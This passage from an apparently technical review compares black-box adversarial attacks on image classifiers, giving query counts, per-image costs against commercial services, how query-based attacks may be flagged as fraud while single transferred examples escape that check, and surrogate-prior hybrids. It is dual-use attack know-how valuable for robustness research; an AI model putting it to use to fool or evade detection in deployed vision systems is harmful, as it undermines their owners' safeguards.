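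Searching a smaller space helped at least as much as momentum. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller space, had the lowest distance in the table for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. ARS-OPT-S uses 56 by 56 colour perturbations, which have 9,408 values instead of 268,203. This divides d in the formula by 28.5 and raises the typical alignment by a factor of 5.3, if the smaller space still contains good perturbations. Momentum without the smaller space helped on Swin and in targeted attacks, but slightly worsened the final result in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4.

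NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks therefore fits Square Attack better than it fits these label-only attacks, most of which still make large changes to the input after 2,000 queries.

### How the victim's sensitivity changes the number of queries

A score-based attacker has to detect a small change in the victim's answer, and a more sensitive victim makes that change larger. Suppose random noise with standard deviation s affects each answer. To estimate a slope g with a relative error of r, the attacker must repeat each pair of queries about

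n = s² ÷ (2h²r²g²)

times. With s and h both 0.01 and a tolerated error of 50%, a slope of 1 takes two pairs. A slope of 0.1 takes 200.

Rounding can completely hide the effect of a small change to a pixel. If the victim reports scores to two decimal places and the slope is 1, raising and lowering a pixel by 0.0001 gives two scores that differ by only 0.0002, which usually disappears in the rounding. The attacker needs a step of about 0.005, or 0.05 if the slope is 0.1. Steps this large give the average slope over a wider range, which is a poor estimate of the gradient where the score curves sharply.

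Square Attack works better in flat regions because it makes large changes and only checks whether the score improved. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network from Mądry's laboratory that masks its gradients from L2 attacks. With an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while one run of Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries left 2.4%.

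For label-only attacks, the height of the scores doesn't matter. The Boundary Attack found perturbations of similar size on distilled and ordinary MNIST networks, although distillation makes the probabilities almost flat. What matters is how steep the score difference S is at the boundary compared with how quickly its slope changes. Chen and colleagues, who designed HopSkipJump, prove that the expected estimate has an alignment with the true gradient of at least

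1 − 9L²δ²d² ÷ (8‖∇S‖²),

where δ is the distance to the random points and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes nearby. If Lδd/‖∇S‖ is 0.2, the alignment is at least 0.955. If the slope halves and everything else stays the same, the bound falls to 0.82. Multiplying S by ten changes neither the bound nor any label.

The bound applies to the average over infinitely many random points. A real attacker can use only a limited number of points, and a randomised victim model makes each one less informative. If noise flips a quarter of the labels near the boundary, the signal in the average halves, so the attacker needs about four times as many points for the same accuracy.

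### Queries compared with a single transferred input

A query-based attack adapts to the victim, so it doesn't depend on gradient alignment with a surrogate. Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images against Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples transferred from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 less often, despite a larger budget of 16/255. Among the gradient attacks, MI-FGSM succeeded on 37.4% of images, VMI-FGSM on 57.3% and GRA on 81.9%.

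But a transfer attacker sends only one input. Ilyas and colleagues gave Clarifai, a commercial image service, as an example of what queries cost. In 2018 it charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 after the first 2,500. In 2019, according to the HopSkipJump team, Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At those rates, ignoring the free queries, one image would have cost:

| Attack | Queries | Price | Shortest time |
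|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted, mean | 197 | $0.47 | 7 seconds |
| NES with all scores, targeted, median | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| ZOO, untargeted, maximum | 384,000 | $922 | 3.6 hours |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, mean | 1.2 million | $2,880 | 11 hours |
| NES with labels only, targeted, median | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

The model's owner may also notice the queries. The HopSkipJump paper notes that a service could treat a burst of very similar images as fraud and block it. This kind of check can't detect a single transferred example, because it has no similar images to compare it with. But if that example fails, the attacker has no feedback for improving it and may not get a second chance.

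The two attacks also fail in different ways. A label-only attack starts with an image that already fools the victim and uses queries to make the change smaller. If the model's owner stops the attack early, the image still works but may look obviously altered. A transferred example stays within its perturbation budget but may not fool the victim.

### Combining queries with a surrogate

The simplest hybrid sends a transferred example first and starts a query-based attack only if it fails. If transfer works on a share p of images and the query-based attack takes Q queries on average, the hybrid averages

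1 + (1 − p) · Q.

Running VMI-FGSM first, and Square Attack only on the images where it fails, would take about 85 queries per image on average, given VMI-FGSM's 57.3% success rate on Inception-v3. That is less than half of the 197 queries Square Attack takes alone. The real saving is probably smaller, since images on which the transfer attack fails may also take more queries.

A label-only attacker can also start from a successful transferred example. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L∞ budget of 16/255 limits the L2 distance to 24.3. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Swin, HopSkipJump's average L2 distance was 27.32 after 4,000 queries and 17.92 after 6,000. Starting from a transferred example could therefore save more than 4,000 queries.

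Other hybrids use the surrogate throughout the attack. At each step they add its gradient to the random directions as a prior, an informed guess at the right direction. The difficulty is deciding how much to trust it. One option is to treat the prior like any other direction and use only the sign of its effect. Another is to measure how strongly the victim responds to the prior, which takes extra binary searches, and weight it accordingly. For 200 directions in an image of 268,203 values, Ma and colleagues' analysis implies roughly these alignments with the victim's true gradient:

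| Prior's own alignment | Equal weights | Measured weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless) | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.20 |

A good prior has little influence when it is weighted equally with 199 random directions. Measured weights preserve its influence. They also keep a useless prior from making the attack worse, except for the queries used to measure it.

The experiments on Inception-v4 show the same pattern. After 2,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean distance was 48.23. Adding a prior from Inception-ResNet-v2 reduced it to 42.40 with equal weights and to 18.13 with measured weights.

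PARS-OPT is the version of ARS-OPT that uses measured weights. These are its mean distances in untargeted attacks:

| Victim | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | none (ARS-OPT) | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 14.02 | 6.31 | 3.82 |
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |
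| Swin | none (ARS-OPT) | 41.91 | 20.04 | 7.21 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 | 29.26 | 12.77 | 5.01 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 12.73 | 6.11 | 3.23 |

With one surrogate of a similar design to Inception-v4, the attack on that model reached ARS-OPT's final distance after roughly 3,200 queries instead of 10,000. On Swin, a transformer, the attack needed about 7,100 queries with the convolutional ResNet-50 as its surrogate. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced that to about 3,700.

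In targeted attacks, the surrogate's advantage disappeared as the number of queries grew. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate for Swin, PARS-OPT was barely ahead after 2,000 queries (38.01 against 38.85) and slightly behind after 20,000 (7.29 against 6.96). Even on Inception-v4, where the surrogate was better matched, PARS-OPT had a large early lead but ended slightly behind (13.67 against 12.69). This is possibly because a direction leading to the target class in the victim may lead to a different class in the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then have to choose another target for the surrogate, and the surrogate's gradient may point to the wrong boundary.

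The Biased Boundary Attack, an older hybrid, shows how a surrogate can help early but not later. On Inception-v4, its mean distance after 2,000 queries was 28.44, well below HopSkipJump's 44.53, but after 10,000 queries it was 14.19, above HopSkipJump's 11.65. Not all of the early lead comes from the surrogate, because the attack also favours smooth, low-frequency changes. Ma and colleagues criticise such attacks for setting the surrogate's weight by trial and error, which leaves no good way to reduce that weight when the surrogate is misleading.

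A surrogate can help even when its architecture differs from the victim's. Xu and colleagues also attacked a CLIP model built on a vision transformer, counting an untargeted attack as successful if its L2 distance was below √(0.001d), where d is the number of input values. This threshold is 12.3 for a 224 by 224 colour image. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images without a surrogate, 65.8% with ResNet-50, and 78.8% with both ResNet-50 and ConViT. With ResNet-50, it succeeded on 36.2% after 2,000 queries, more than it did without a surrogate after 10,000.

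These savings don't count the work of obtaining the surrogate, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out about earlier hybrids.
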